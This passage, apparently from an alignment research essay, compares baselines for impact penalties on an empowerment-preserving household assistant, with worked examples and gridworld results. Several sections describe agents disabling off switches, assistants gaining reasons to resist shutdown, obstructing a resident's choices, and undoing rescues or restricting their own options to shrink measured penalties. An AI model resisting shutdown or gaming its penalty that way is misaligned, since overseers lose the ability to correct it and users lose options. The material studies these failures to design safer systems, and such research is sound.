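As written, the formula doesn't achieve this if an unattainable goal has a value of 0, because $\zeta_i$ then multiplies zero. Suppose the resident's bedroom and study are worth 10 each and $\zeta_i = 0.5$. An action that makes the bedroom worthless and raises the study to 20 scores 20. An action that lowers the bedroom to 4 and raises the study to 16 scores only $16 + 0.5 \times 4 = 18$, so the formula ranks the complete loss higher. Applying $\zeta_i$ to the size of the fall instead of the remaining value would correct this.

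In the paper's simulation, which doesn't test the formula, a simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four actions that have equal average rewards, while the value she places on each drifts at random. Without an assistant, she keeps choosing all four at similar rates. When an assistant recommends whichever action it estimates she values most and raises that action's value by only 1/200 of the random drift, one action gradually displaces the others.

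An assistant that knew only her initial values reduced this effect but didn't prevent it. This doesn't show that the starting-state baseline fails, because the initial values only determined what the assistant recommended, and it was not penalized when her later values moved away from them. In the version that did preserve her choices, Mitelut and colleagues limited how far the assistant could deplete an action's value. That limit is a fixed floor rather than a comparison with any earlier state, and they describe the result as trivial.

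The simulation is more useful as an example of gradual loss. The person's effective empowerment fell towards 0, but all four actions stayed available, so her potential empowerment remained at 2 bits if each action has its own result. Each nudge was so small that a limit on the loss per step could allow them all. A comparison with the starting state would show the accumulated fall if it used effective empowerment.

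### Accepting shutdown

Turner objects that the current-state variant penalises an agent for letting people switch it off. The penalty he is considering applies to changes in the agent's own abilities, and shutdown removes those abilities entirely. The same objection seems to apply to the starting state, since the agent is running then too.

Experiments on this point conflict. Turner and colleagues built a gridworld that shuts the agent down unless it disables an off switch within two steps. Their starting-state agent disabled the switch unless the penalty weight was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with any of their starting-state penalties left the switch alone. They suggest this was probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner's team used planners with a perfect model of the world, while Krakovna's used agents that learned by trial and error.

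If the penalty is based on the resident's abilities instead, shutdown affects it only through the help she loses. If she can reach all eight rooms by herself, she loses 0 bits of empowerment when the assistant is switched off, and the objection no longer applies. If she can't climb the stairs alone, she loses 1 bit, and the assistant has a reason to resist shutdown.

Even when the off switch is listed among her options, disabling it can still be a smaller loss than permanent shutdown. Suppose the switch is downstairs. She can be in any of eight rooms with the assistant on or any of four with it off, which again makes 12 outcomes. Permanent shutdown leaves her four of these, while disabling the switch leaves her eight. The comparison reverses if she can turn the assistant back on whenever she likes. Shutdown then causes no loss, because she can still reach all 12 outcomes, while disabling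 the switch still reduces her empowerment by 0.58 bits.

The two baselines also differ in how they treat the loss of help that the assistant has added since it began. Suppose it has opened up eight more places that she can reach only with its help, for a total of 16. Shutting it down takes her empowerment from 4 bits back to 3. This is no loss compared with the starting state, but the current-state variant counts it as a loss of 1 bit. Under that variant, the assistant has more reason to avoid shutdown as it becomes more useful.

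Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI system whose objective is human empowerment will tend to accept correction and to protect itself from harm. These tendencies can conflict when a resident depends on her assistant.

### Short tasks in static settings

If nothing in the surroundings changes unless the assistant acts, the starting state is the same as the state that would have resulted if the assistant had done nothing. The assistant has then caused every fall in the resident's empowerment, so the baseline gives the right answer without a model of what would have happened otherwise. In a static room, the robot that broke the toy train walked safely around a vase. In the static levels of SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley found that a moderate penalty gave a good trade-off between finishing the task and limiting damage, although the agents still did a lot of damage. With larger penalties, the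 agents tended towards inaction and never completed their goals.

Suppose a household assistant moves furniture for an hour while the resident is out. With the starting state as the baseline, we could count the rooms she can reach before and after, and hold the assistant responsible for the difference. If she makes an irreversible change to the house about once a month, the chance that one falls within that hour is roughly 1 in 700, and her absence makes it lower still. Over a year of service, she would make about twelve such changes, and the assistant would have a reason to prevent each of them. Naiff and Goel set this baseline aside because it pushes an agent to force the world back to its initial state. That objection matters little for the hour-long task but a great deal for the year of service.

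## Doing nothing from the start as baseline

A house and its resident keep changing even when the assistant does nothing, and the starting-state baseline holds the assistant responsible for those changes. The initial inaction baseline tries to remove them by simulation. The designer takes a model of the house and the resident, begins at the starting state $s_0$, and has the simulated assistant take the no-op at every step up to the present. After *t* no-ops the simulated house is in a state written $s_t^{(0)}$, and the resident's empowerment there is the baseline for step *t*:

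$$\text{loss}_t = \max\big(E(s_t^{(0)}) - E(s_t),\, 0\big)$$

Human empowerment and its baseline are compared at the same time step, so the baseline changes as the simulated house changes. The simulated assistant is present but idle in this baseline, whereas the no-AI baseline removes it.

| What happens | Her bits at steps 1, 2, 3 | Baseline bits at steps 1, 2, 3 | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
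| Case 1: the boxes fall | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Case 2: the wedge stays in | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Case 2: the assistant pulls the wedge at step 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Case 3: the resident's own decision | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Case 4: the resident follows advice | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 1 |

The assistant is now penalized for the fallen boxes and for its advice, but not for the decision the resident made by herself. The difference between cases 3 and 4 comes entirely from the simulated resident, so if the model wrongly predicts that she would have kept all eight rooms, the assistant is penalized in case 3 as well.

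With a correct model, this baseline gives the assistant no reason to obstruct her. The loss is never negative, and an assistant that does nothing matches its own simulation, so it scores 0 at every step. No other policy can have a lower penalty, whatever the weight $\beta$. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* proves the same result for its own measure, but only for deterministic worlds, where each action has one outcome.

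The incentive can return when events are random. Suppose the resident has a 10% probability of closing the four rooms, whatever the assistant does. If the designer averages over simulated runs, the baseline is $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.9$ bits. When she does close the rooms, an idle assistant shows a loss of 0.9 bits, which it can avoid by stopping her. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* discusses a similar case, in which a person who walks into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. It proposes comparing the agent with the idle history in which the same chance events occurred. A designer can do this in software by reusing the same random numbers, but can't rerun a real resident's behavior.

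Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes under the two policies instead of two specific histories. For empowerment, one could compare the two averages. An idle assistant would show no loss, because both averages are 2.9 bits. But gains in one possible future can offset losses in another. An assistant that always stopped her from closing the rooms would raise the average to 3 bits, and could then bar four rooms itself with 10% probability without any measured loss.

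### Putting the vase back

The initial inaction baseline is best known for a different failure, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated with a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving, and each episode lasts 20 steps. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 0 means it puts the rescued vase back on the belt to break and 1 means it leaves the vase off.

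With the initial inaction baseline, the result depended on how the penalty measured deviation:

| Measure | Counting falls only | Counting rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, discounted | put the vase back | put the vase back |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | left it off | put the vase back |
| Attainable utility, discounted | mixed | put the vase back |

The cruder unreachability measure produced the same pattern. The agent put the vase back under the discounted version and left it off under the undiscounted version. Krakovna and colleagues suspect the results were mixed because learning had not converged.

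To see why discounting matters, suppose the agent has rescued the vase and would need three steps to break it. In the idle world the vase is already broken, so the broken-vase state has a reachability of 1. From the agent's actual position, at the experiment's discount of 0.99 per step, the same state has a reachability of only $0.99^3 \approx 0.97$. The measure records a loss of 0.03 for that state at every step until the agent breaks the vase. Without discounting, any state the agent can eventually reach counts as 1, so an agent that can still break the vase has lost nothing. The rescue has also kept all the states with an intact vase within reach. A one-sided measure does not count that gain, but an absolute measure counts it as a deviation, which the agent can remove only by breaking the vase.

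Turner and colleagues ran their own version of the test, and their attainable-utility agent with this baseline also put the vase back. Krakovna has since become less enthusiastic about the test. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that the agent in her first version kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. She fixed this by making the vase, once put back, travel ahead of the agent so that the agent could never catch up with it. She regards the reward as badly designed because the agent receives it once for rescuing the vase and receives nothing for the vase being intact afterwards.

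### A rescue the assistant may undo

A simple count of the resident's rooms behaves like the undiscounted, one-sided measure. In case 2 the idle world has four rooms from step 2 on, so the loss is 0 whether the wedge is in or out. The penalty therefore neither rewards nor discourages pulling out the wedge. If the assistant gains even 0.01 units of reward by returning the wedge to the toolbox, it will do so whatever the value of $\beta$. A limit on loss also permits this.

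Under this baseline, the assistant may also bar rooms it didn't save. After wedging the door, it could leave the wedge in place and bar the other four rooms, which were never going to jam. The resident would still have 2 bits, the same as if the assistant had done nothing, even if one of the barred rooms were her bedroom.

Comparing option by option, as relative reachability does, would count the barred bedroom as a loss. But it can also reward the assistant for undoing a rescue, rather than merely permitting it. Suppose the assistant keeps the door from jamming with a large prop that blocks a cupboard. The resident can reach eight rooms, whereas in the idle world she could reach four rooms and the cupboard. Measured in bits, she is better off, with 3 instead of $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$. Counted option by option over the nine places, she has lost one, and the four saved rooms don't offset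 it. The measure therefore records a loss of $1/9$ at every step until the assistant removes the prop and lets the door jam. The discounted penalties failed on the vase for the same reason: they counted a small harm from the rescue and ignored its benefit. Weighting the options and adding gains to losses before discarding any net gain would remove this incentive, but it would also permit the barred bedroom if the saved rooms carried enough weight.

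### When undoing is the right thing to do

The repeated penalty that makes an agent smash a rescued vase also gives it a reason to repair damage, for example by clearing the corridor after the boxes fall in case 1. Krakovna said on AXRP that she at first preferred the stepwise baseline because it removes every incentive to offset, but later came to think that some offsetting is good, such as closing the front door on the way out.

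Some reversals of a loss are unwelcome, though. Suppose that in case 4 the resident had locked the four rooms only because the assistant advised it. The assistant would have a reason to unlock them or talk her out of her decision, even if the advice was sound and she was happy with it. Naiff and Goel worry particularly about reversing old changes, because people may have made decisions that depend on them.

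A good simulation can capture some of this dependence. Suppose that in the idle world the door jams at step 2 and the resident has a carpenter fix it at step 5. The baseline then returns to eight rooms. In the real world the wedge holds, so she never calls the carpenter. If the assistant pulls out the wedge at step 10, she has four rooms against a baseline of eight, and the assistant is penalized for a loss of 1 bit until she gets the door repaired. But if no carpenter could have fixed the door, pulling out the wedge carries no penalty, even if the resident has spent months setting up a workshop behind the door.

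*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* recommends keeping the initial inaction baseline and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. Instead of a single reward for rescuing the vase, the agent would receive a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is intact and 0 otherwise. The agent would then lose all later rewards if it broke the vase.

In the house, the assistant could earn 1 unit per step while the door stays open, which would outweigh the 0.01 units for tidying away the wedge. But this only works if the designer knew that the open door was the point of the task. If the assistant had wedged it to bring in a sofa, the task reward would depend on the sofa, and nothing would protect the four rooms. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, similarly objected that people want a cure for cancer because of everything patients will go on to do with their lives, and no designer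 can put all of that into a reward. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no good answer.

Lindner and colleagues raise three further objections. Some tasks have no final state to reward. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. For example, with a reward of 5 units per step and $\beta = 3$, the assistant would bar four other rooms if that were the only way to keep the door open. An agent rewarded at every step also has a reason to avoid shutdown. When the reward is for preserving a person's options, the incentive to interfere also returns. If the resident decides to close the rooms herself, the penalty stays at 0, but the assistant loses its reward for the open door and so has a reason to stop her.

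### Resetting the baseline after a reward

Another fix keeps the single reward but restarts the idle simulation from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. Once the vase is off the belt, the new simulation has it standing safely beside the belt, so putting it back counts as a loss.

Resetting the baseline when the assistant earns its reward suits a person's options better than the state-based reward does, because the designer doesn't have to list the options. If the assistant earns its reward for delivering the sofa at step 2, with the wedge still in the door, the new baseline is eight rooms. Pulling the wedge at step 3 counts as a loss of 1 bit. The reset protects whatever the resident can do at the moment of the reward, including options she gained by accident.

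Resetting the baseline also leaves out damage that is already under way. If the assistant earns its reward in case 1 for stacking the boxes, the simulation restarts with the stack in the corridor. The boxes then fall in the simulation too, even though the assistant is idle there, so the measured loss is 0. To prevent this, the designer has to compare two predicted futures before resetting, one from the current state and one from the old baseline state, with the assistant idle in both. The assistant is then penalized for the collapse before it happens, but after that penalty it has no further reason to take the stack down.

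Resetting can also reduce the penalty for lasting harm. An assistant that bars four rooms is normally penalized at every step, but if it completes a small task straight afterwards, the barred rooms become part of the baseline and the penalties stop. The method also needs rewards to be rare. If the assistant receives a reward at every step, the baseline resets at every step and becomes a version of the stepwise baseline. On AXRP, Krakovna described resetting as "a bit hacky".

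### A penalty that depends on the clock

A reward has the *Markov property* if it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there or how long it took. Standard reinforcement-learning methods assume this property because they estimate one value for each state and use it whenever the agent visits that state.

The initial inaction baseline breaks this assumption. In case 2, a house with four reachable rooms counts as a loss of 1 bit at step 1, before the door would have jammed, but as no loss at step 2. Adding the time to the state description solves the problem in principle, but the same house at different moments then counts as different states, so the assistant has more to learn.

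A method that takes less computation is to run the idle simulation once, pick one of its states at random, and use that state as the baseline for the whole episode. This restores the Markov property but brings back part of the interference problem. In case 3, the idle run has 8, 8, 4 and 4 rooms at its four moments, so the baseline is equally likely to have eight rooms or four. An idle assistant is penalized $2\beta$ for the resident's decision if the baseline has eight rooms and nothing if it has four. The average penalty is $\beta$, half the penalty under the starting-state baseline, and the assistant can still avoid it by keeping her from the doors.

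A designer can avoid this by calculating a single penalty at the start. To do so, they pick a random number of steps *N*, simulate the assistant's intended policy and the inaction policy for *N* steps each, and compare the results. The loss in case 3 is then zero for any *N*. If *N* is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the average loss is $1/3$ of a bit in case 1 and $2/3$ in case 4. This preserves the right distinctions between the cases, but it needs a model that predicts how the resident will respond to everything the assistant might do. Simulating inaction only requires predicting how she behaves when the assistant does nothing.

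### The off switch

In Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test, agents with this baseline disabled the switch if their relative reachability or attainable utility penalty was one-sided, counting only lost abilities. Agents with the absolute versions, which also count the abilities gained by staying on, did not disable it. Neither did Turner and colleagues' agent, which had an absolute penalty and the same baseline. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

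If we measure the resident's empowerment, the answer depends on what she would have done with the switch. Suppose she can reach all eight rooms without help, and we count being in a room with the assistant on and being there with it off as separate outcomes. With a working switch she has 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. She has eight, or 3 bits, if the assistant is permanently shut down or if it disables the switch and stays on.

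| Kind of shutdown | Baseline | Loss if the assistant accepts it | Loss if the assistant disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, and she would have done it anyway | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Permanent, and she does it because of something the assistant did | 4 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| She can turn the assistant back on | 4 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The penalty favours accepting shutdown only in the last row. In the other two rows, the penalty is the same whether or not the assistant accepts shutdown, so the choice depends on the task reward, and an assistant with an unfinished task has a reason to disable the switch. The middle row is the most worrying because people are especially likely to want to turn a machine off after it has done something wrong.

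### Filtering out what would have been lost anyway

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* derives a very similar measure from a different idea, that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. The agent earns an additional reward for its ability to complete an unknown future task, such as putting flowers in the vase. By itself, this reward would lead the agent to take food away from people, since a future task might involve the food.

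To prevent this, the method runs the inaction policy from the start for as many steps as the agent has taken. It then imagines two agents pursuing the same future goal, one from the real state and one from the idle state, and pays only when both have arrived. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the idle-world agent needs $n'$, the value of the goal is

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. Arriving before the idle-world agent earns nothing extra. A goal that is impossible in the idle world is worth 0 whatever the real agent does, so it drops out. In deterministic worlds, the shortfall from the highest possible value is $\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n,\, 0)$, which is the same quantity that one-sided relative reachability adds up.

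The same calculation works for the resident if she walks to each goal herself. The four rooms she closes in case 3 have no value in either world, so the assistant gains nothing by keeping them open. The rooms the assistant saves in case 2 also have no value, and the method does not protect them from being lost again.

The paper tested the filter in a sushi restaurant where the agent had to take a longer route to knock the dish off the belt. Without the filter, the agent took that detour in every episode, which suggests that the incentive to interfere can outweigh some delay. With the filter, it never took the detour. When a small neural network estimated the values, the rates were 0.64 per episode without the filter and 0.05 with it. The filter made no difference to the side effects in the paper's vase and box-pushing worlds, where nothing changed unless the agent acted.

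Without a perfect simulator, these agents learned from their own experience what happens after a no-op. Where they had never tried one, they assumed the state would stay the same. This worked about as well as an exact model in the gridworlds. It could fail badly in a house, because an assistant that had never been idle while the resident closed rooms would assume she would otherwise have kept all eight open, and would be penalized for her decision.

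### Long deployments

The longer an assistant works, the less its idle simulation resembles the real house. Krakovna said on AXRP that for an agent acting continuously, the world in which it did nothing becomes "more and more different" and no longer seems relevant. After three years, the resident in the simulation might have tired of the housework and moved to a two-room flat. The baseline would then be 1 bit, and the assistant could block the real resident from six of her eight rooms without penalty. Or the simulated resident might have hired a builder and doubled the size of her house. The baseline would then be 4 bits, and the assistant would be penalized for a loss of 1 bit at every step, although the real resident has eight rooms only because she was content with them.

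Errors also accumulate. If a simulation has a 1% chance each day of going wrong about something important, it has only about a 3% chance of still being right after a year. Lindner and colleagues add that many environments are chaotic, so even an ordinary movement can eventually lead to a very different history. If the measure counts all such differences, the assistant may do best by never acting. Counting rooms leaves out many of them, since a change in the weather usually doesn't affect the doors, but a resident's decision to move still affects the count.

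Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing for that period. They think some incentive to undo temporary effects within the period is desirable, and that the danger is in reversing changes made long ago. The length of the period is hard to choose. If the plan covered only steps 1 and 2, the agent would miss the boxes that fall at step 3, and if it covered several years, the agent would be comparing the resident with somebody living in a different house.

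## Doing nothing for one step as baseline

The simulated house can't drift away from the real one if the simulation restarts at every step. Turner and colleagues introduced this comparison as part of attainable utility preservation, their method of penalizing an agent for changing what it could achieve. Before each move, the agent compares the action it is considering with the no-op, starting from the state it is actually in:

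$$\text{penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\big|$$

Here $Q_i(s, a)$ is the most reward of kind $i$ that the agent could still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the no-op. The same comparison for the resident's empowerment gives

$$\text{loss}_t = \max\big(E(s_t^{(t-1)}) - E(s_t),\, 0\big)$$

where $s_t^{(t-1)}$ is the stepwise baseline state, with a no-op in place of the assistant's last action.

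This baseline removes several difficulties of the initial inaction baseline. A simulated resident who moved out three years ago no longer matters, because every simulation starts in today's house. The penalty depends only on the action and the state before it, so the assistant doesn't need to keep track of time. A no-op scores 0 even when events are random, as long as the designer averages over the same chance events on both sides of the comparison. Turner and colleagues tie the baseline to an assumption that the world keeps adjusting to what the agent does, which is meant to allow for people who respond to the agent.

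The stepwise baseline also counts a loss when the assistant takes away rooms it has rescued. At step 3 of case 2, the resident would keep eight rooms if the assistant did nothing, so pulling out the wedge counts as a loss of 1 bit. In case 3, she closes four rooms whether or not the assistant does anything at that step, so the loss is 0.

However, this baseline fails in case 1. Right after the assistant stacks the boxes, the resident has eight rooms, the same number as without the stack. The boxes fall at step 3 whatever the assistant does at that step, so she then has four rooms either way. The assistant therefore gets no penalty for cutting off half the house. The advice in case 4 also goes unpenalized, because by the time the resident acts on it, she has heard it in both the actual and the baseline world.

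### Inaction rollouts

Krakovna and colleagues fix this by letting both worlds run on. An *inaction rollout* is a predicted future in which the assistant does nothing from a given state on. The designer predicts one rollout from the state that the action produced and another from the state that the no-op would have produced. For empowerment, the *rollout value* condenses each future into one number:

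$$RV(s_t) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k E(s_{t+k}^{(t)})$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops from $s_t$. The factor $1 - \gamma$ makes the weights sum to 1, so a resident who would have 3 bits of empowerment at every step has a rollout value of 3. The loss is now the fall in rollout value, $\max(RV(s'_t) - RV(s_t), 0)$.

In case 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$, the rollout value at step 1 is 3 bits without the stack. With the stack, the resident has 3 bits at steps 1 and 2, with weights of 0.1 and 0.09, and 2 bits from step 3 on, with a total weight of 0.81. Her rollout value is then $0.19 \times 3 + 0.81 \times 2 = 2.19$ bits, so the assistant incurs a loss of 0.81 bits when it stacks the boxes. A limit of half a bit would therefore prevent it from stacking them.

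A permanent loss of 1 bit that starts $d$ steps after the action counts as $\gamma^d$ bits. If the assistant deletes a backup that the resident will need in 50 steps, the loss counts as 0.005 bits with a discount of 0.9 and about 0.6 bits with a discount of 0.99. A higher discount requires longer predictions, because the first 22 steps carry about 90% of the weight at 0.9, but it takes about 230 steps to reach that share at 0.99.

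In a deterministic world, the designer can compute the sum recursively as $RV(s) = (1-\gamma)E(s) + \gamma RV(I(s))$, where $I(s)$ is the state after one no-op. The recursion in Krakovna and colleagues' paper multiplies the last term by an extra $1 - \gamma$, so it doesn't reproduce the sum.

Turner and colleagues used a simpler method that compares the two futures at a single later moment. This takes less computation, but the result depends on which moment the designer picks. A comparison at step 3 shows the full 1-bit loss from the boxes, while a comparison at step 2 shows no loss. A late comparison also misses any blockage that has already cleared.

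With rollouts and $\gamma = 0.9$, the four cases come out as follows:

| What the assistant does | Rollout value after it | Rollout value after a no-op | One-sided loss | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: stacks the boxes at step 1 | 2.19 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Case 1: clears the stack at step 2 | 3 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Case 2: wedges the door at step 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Case 2: pulls the wedge at step 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
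| Case 3: does nothing at step 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3: stops the resident at step 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Case 4: gives the advice at step 1 | 2.1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The one-sided loss distinguishes the resident's own decision from the one she makes on advice, if the model correctly predicts her response. In case 3, it gives the assistant no reason to obstruct her, but it doesn't discourage obstruction, because stopping her counts as a gain and so isn't penalized. The absolute difference penalizes obstruction, but it also penalizes the wedge and the repair.

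### A longer horizon in place of rollouts

Measuring empowerment over a longer horizon can partly replace a rollout. Suppose the resident needs three steps to walk down the corridor to the far rooms. When the assistant stacks the boxes at step 1, she can no longer get through before they fall, so a measure of where she could be several steps later includes four rooms instead of eight. The 1-bit loss appears at step 1, without a rollout.

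If she can instead get through in one step, she could be in any of the eight rooms after the boxes fall, although she would be trapped in four of them. A measure that counts only her possible end points still gives 3 bits, so it shows no loss from the stack. It would also show no loss if she could clear the stack herself at step 2, even if she didn't know it was about to fall.

Turner and colleagues describe a similar problem with measuring what the agent can achieve. If the agent has two steps to disable its off-switch, as in their gridworld, disabling it at once should count as a large change, because otherwise the agent would be off forever. But they assume that after one no-op the agent acts optimally for the goal being measured, which means disabling the switch at the next step. The penalty is then only 1 instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount of 0.996.

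A long-horizon measure of potential empowerment also fails to detect the loss from the advice in case 4. The resident *could* ignore the advice and keep all eight rooms, so her potential empowerment is the same with or without it. The rollout detects the loss because it predicts what she will do.

### Results in the gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the stepwise baseline in five gridworlds. In four of them, an agent had to reach its goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a walking person, disabling its off switch or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back.

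| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | failed | failed | failed | passed | passed |
| Stepwise, absolute difference, with rollouts | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| Stepwise, absolute difference, no rollouts | passed | passed | failed | passed | passed |
| Stepwise, falls only, with rollouts | passed | passed | failed | passed | passed |

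The agents with rollouts had a perfect model and planned nine steps ahead. The agent without rollouts learned by trial and error, and it left the switch alone only when the penalty weight was so high that it would never finish a task. Its failure supports the argument about delayed effects, because disabling the switch is the only side effect in these worlds with a delayed consequence. The length of the rollout made no difference as long as it covered the relevant events.

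Krakovna and colleagues tested the stepwise baseline with rollouts in three worlds. The agent kept both the rescued vase and the sushi safe under every version of the penalty. It still pushed the box into a corner under the unreachability measure, but not under the others. The team had no stepwise result for the off-switch world, because their recursive method of computing rollouts assumes a deterministic world and the off-switch world is not deterministic.

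These results made the stepwise baseline look like the best choice available. But none of the tasks required an agent to start something dangerous and then stop it before it did harm, a situation the baseline handles poorly.

### The open door and the red light

The robot that has to open the front door to go shopping does so at its first step. The rollout predicts what may follow if the door stays open, such as strangers walking in, so the robot incurs a penalty. At its next step, the door is already open in both the actual world and the baseline. Leaving it open now incurs no penalty, and closing it is an improvement that a one-sided loss doesn't reward. If closing the door takes any effort, the robot leaves it open.

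The same happens with the boxes. The assistant incurs a loss of 0.81 bits when it stacks them, and clearing them at step 2 doesn't cancel that loss. With an absolute difference, clearing them adds 0.9 bits, so an assistant that clears the boxes incurs 1.71 bits in total, compared with 0.81 for one that lets them fall. The initial inaction baseline does better here because the penalty continues for as long as the rooms are blocked.

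Krakovna illustrates the problem with a driving example. An agent has to drive a car from one end of a straight road to the other. Once the car accelerates, it keeps its speed unless the agent acts. There is a red light ahead, with a pedestrian crossing.

Suppose the pedestrian has 3 bits of empowerment, which fall to 0 if the car hits her, and the collision comes one step after the car sets off. When the agent accelerates, the rollout is computed as if the agent will do nothing more, so it includes the collision and gives a loss of $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ bits. The agent incurs this loss whether or not it later brakes. At the red light, driving on is now the default, so it adds no further loss. Braking saves the pedestrian, but a one-sided loss ignores this gain, and an absolute difference counts it as a deviation of another 3 bits.

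No penalty weight makes "drive, then brake" the best plan. If the weight is high enough, the agent never sets off. If it is low enough for the agent to drive, the agent does better by running the light, which gets it to the end of the road sooner than braking and incurs the same penalty. A limit of half a bit would prevent the agent from setting off, but would allow the collision if the car were already moving. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to brake, because it compares the outcome with a world in which the car never moved and the pedestrian is unhurt.

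One possible fix is to replace inaction in the rollouts with what the assistant intends to do. If only the rollout from the actual action uses the intended policy, the measure no longer records a loss when the car sets off and the assistant plans to brake. But this compares an active assistant with an inert one, so the value of the active assistant's future help can hide the harm it does.

Using the intended policy on both sides creates another problem. Suppose the assistant is determined to stack the boxes. If it does nothing at step 1, it stacks them at step 2 and they fall at step 4. The no-op delays the loss by one step, so the measured loss from stacking them at step 1 is $0.81 - 0.729 = 0.081$ bits, a tenth of its former size. Any single action therefore seems to matter less when the assistant is more persistent.

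### Limits per step and budgets

Because the stepwise baseline resets before each action, a tolerance of 0.1 bits per step allows a person with 3 bits of empowerment to lose all of it in 30 steps, or half an hour if each step lasts a minute.

Losses that small require her access to wear away gradually, for instance because doors become less and less reliable. Losing one whole room out of eight is a loss of $\log_2(8/7) \approx 0.19$ bits, which exceeds the tolerance. But the tolerance protects somebody with more options less well. An assistant that removes whole options could take a person from 1,024 options down to 14 without exceeding 0.1 bits in any step. It would have to stop there, because going from 14 to 13 loses about 0.107 bits.

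A penalty doesn't have this weakness. Thirty losses of 0.1 bits cost $3\beta$ in total, the same as a single loss of 3 bits. The closest equivalent for a limit is a cumulative budget, which caps the sum of all the stepwise losses:

$$\sum_t \text{loss}_t \le C$$

A budget of half a bit would stop the gradual loss after five steps of 0.1 bits. It has two advantages over a limit measured from the starting state. The resident doesn't use up the assistant's budget when she closes rooms herself, and the assistant always has a permitted action, since doing nothing uses none of the budget.

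However, the budget does run out during ordinary work. Suppose the assistant blocks one room's doorway with furniture each time it cleans, then clears it afterwards. In the rollout, the assistant leaves the furniture there, so each blockage uses 0.19 bits, and clearing the doorway restores none of the budget. After two rooms, the assistant has used 0.39 bits of its half-bit budget, and a third room would exceed it.

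If the designer refunds gains, the assistant can clean all day, but it can also use those gains to offset damage. Wedging the door in case 2 would give it a credit of 0.9 bits, and barring any four of the eight rooms would then leave a net loss of only 0.1 bits. If the designer instead renews the budget every month, the cap once again limits only the rate of loss. At half a bit a month, the resident could lose her 3 bits in six months. A budget without refunds seems the safest of these options for a short job. For a long job, somebody would have to decide which losses the assistant has actually repaired.

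### When doing nothing is dangerous

The stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing for one step is a reasonable standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

An assistant that carries the resident upstairs is in the same position. If it lets go, she falls and can't move, which leaves her with one reachable place and 0 bits. If it locks six of her eight rooms on the way, she ends up with two rooms and 1 bit, which is a gain compared with the fall. Using the absolute difference is worse, because carrying her safely to a house with all its doors open then counts as a deviation of 3 bits, while carrying her to a house with six rooms locked counts as only 1 bit.

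Even where a single idle step is harmless, the problem can recur with rollouts. Suppose the resident relies on the assistant for her meals and would lose all her options after five steps without it. If the assistant bars four rooms now, both rollouts still reach 0 bits at the same time, so the barred rooms reduce her empowerment only in the steps before that. The loss is $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$ bits instead of 1. The more a person depends on the assistant, the more it may take from her without a penalty, so the people who most need protection are protected least.

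Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with a better default, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define a default that suits every task.

### Changing the comparison instead of the conduct

Stuart Armstrong found a different weakness. He showed by example that impact penalties can make an agent *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it would accept a loss now to restrict what it can choose later.

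A robot receives a reward for reaching a blue button and a penalty for changing how easily it could reach a red button, which is irrelevant to its task. Being *n* steps from the red button has value $\gamma^n$, so each step towards or away from it changes that value compared with standing still, and incurs a penalty. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps, starting 7 squares from the red button, passing within 3 squares of it and ending 7 squares away. Most terms in the sum cancel, leaving a total penalty of $2(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$. A 46-step detour that goes as far as 30 squares from the red button has a total penalty of $2(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{30})$.

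Now suppose the robot can, as a free action, block its own southward moves for a while, and that the red button lies three squares south of the middle of the direct route. If the block lasts 12 turns, the quickest way to the red button is to wait in the middle of the route and go south when the block ends, which takes 15 steps. While the robot walks to the blue button, this arrival time is the same whether it takes a step or stands still. The walk therefore adds no penalty, and the robot incurs only a one-time penalty of $\gamma^7 - \gamma^{15}$ for the block.

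With a discount of 0.8, for example, the penalties are 0.60 for the direct route, 0.42 for the detour and 0.17 for the block. The robot therefore does best by restricting its own options, even though going south was never its goal.

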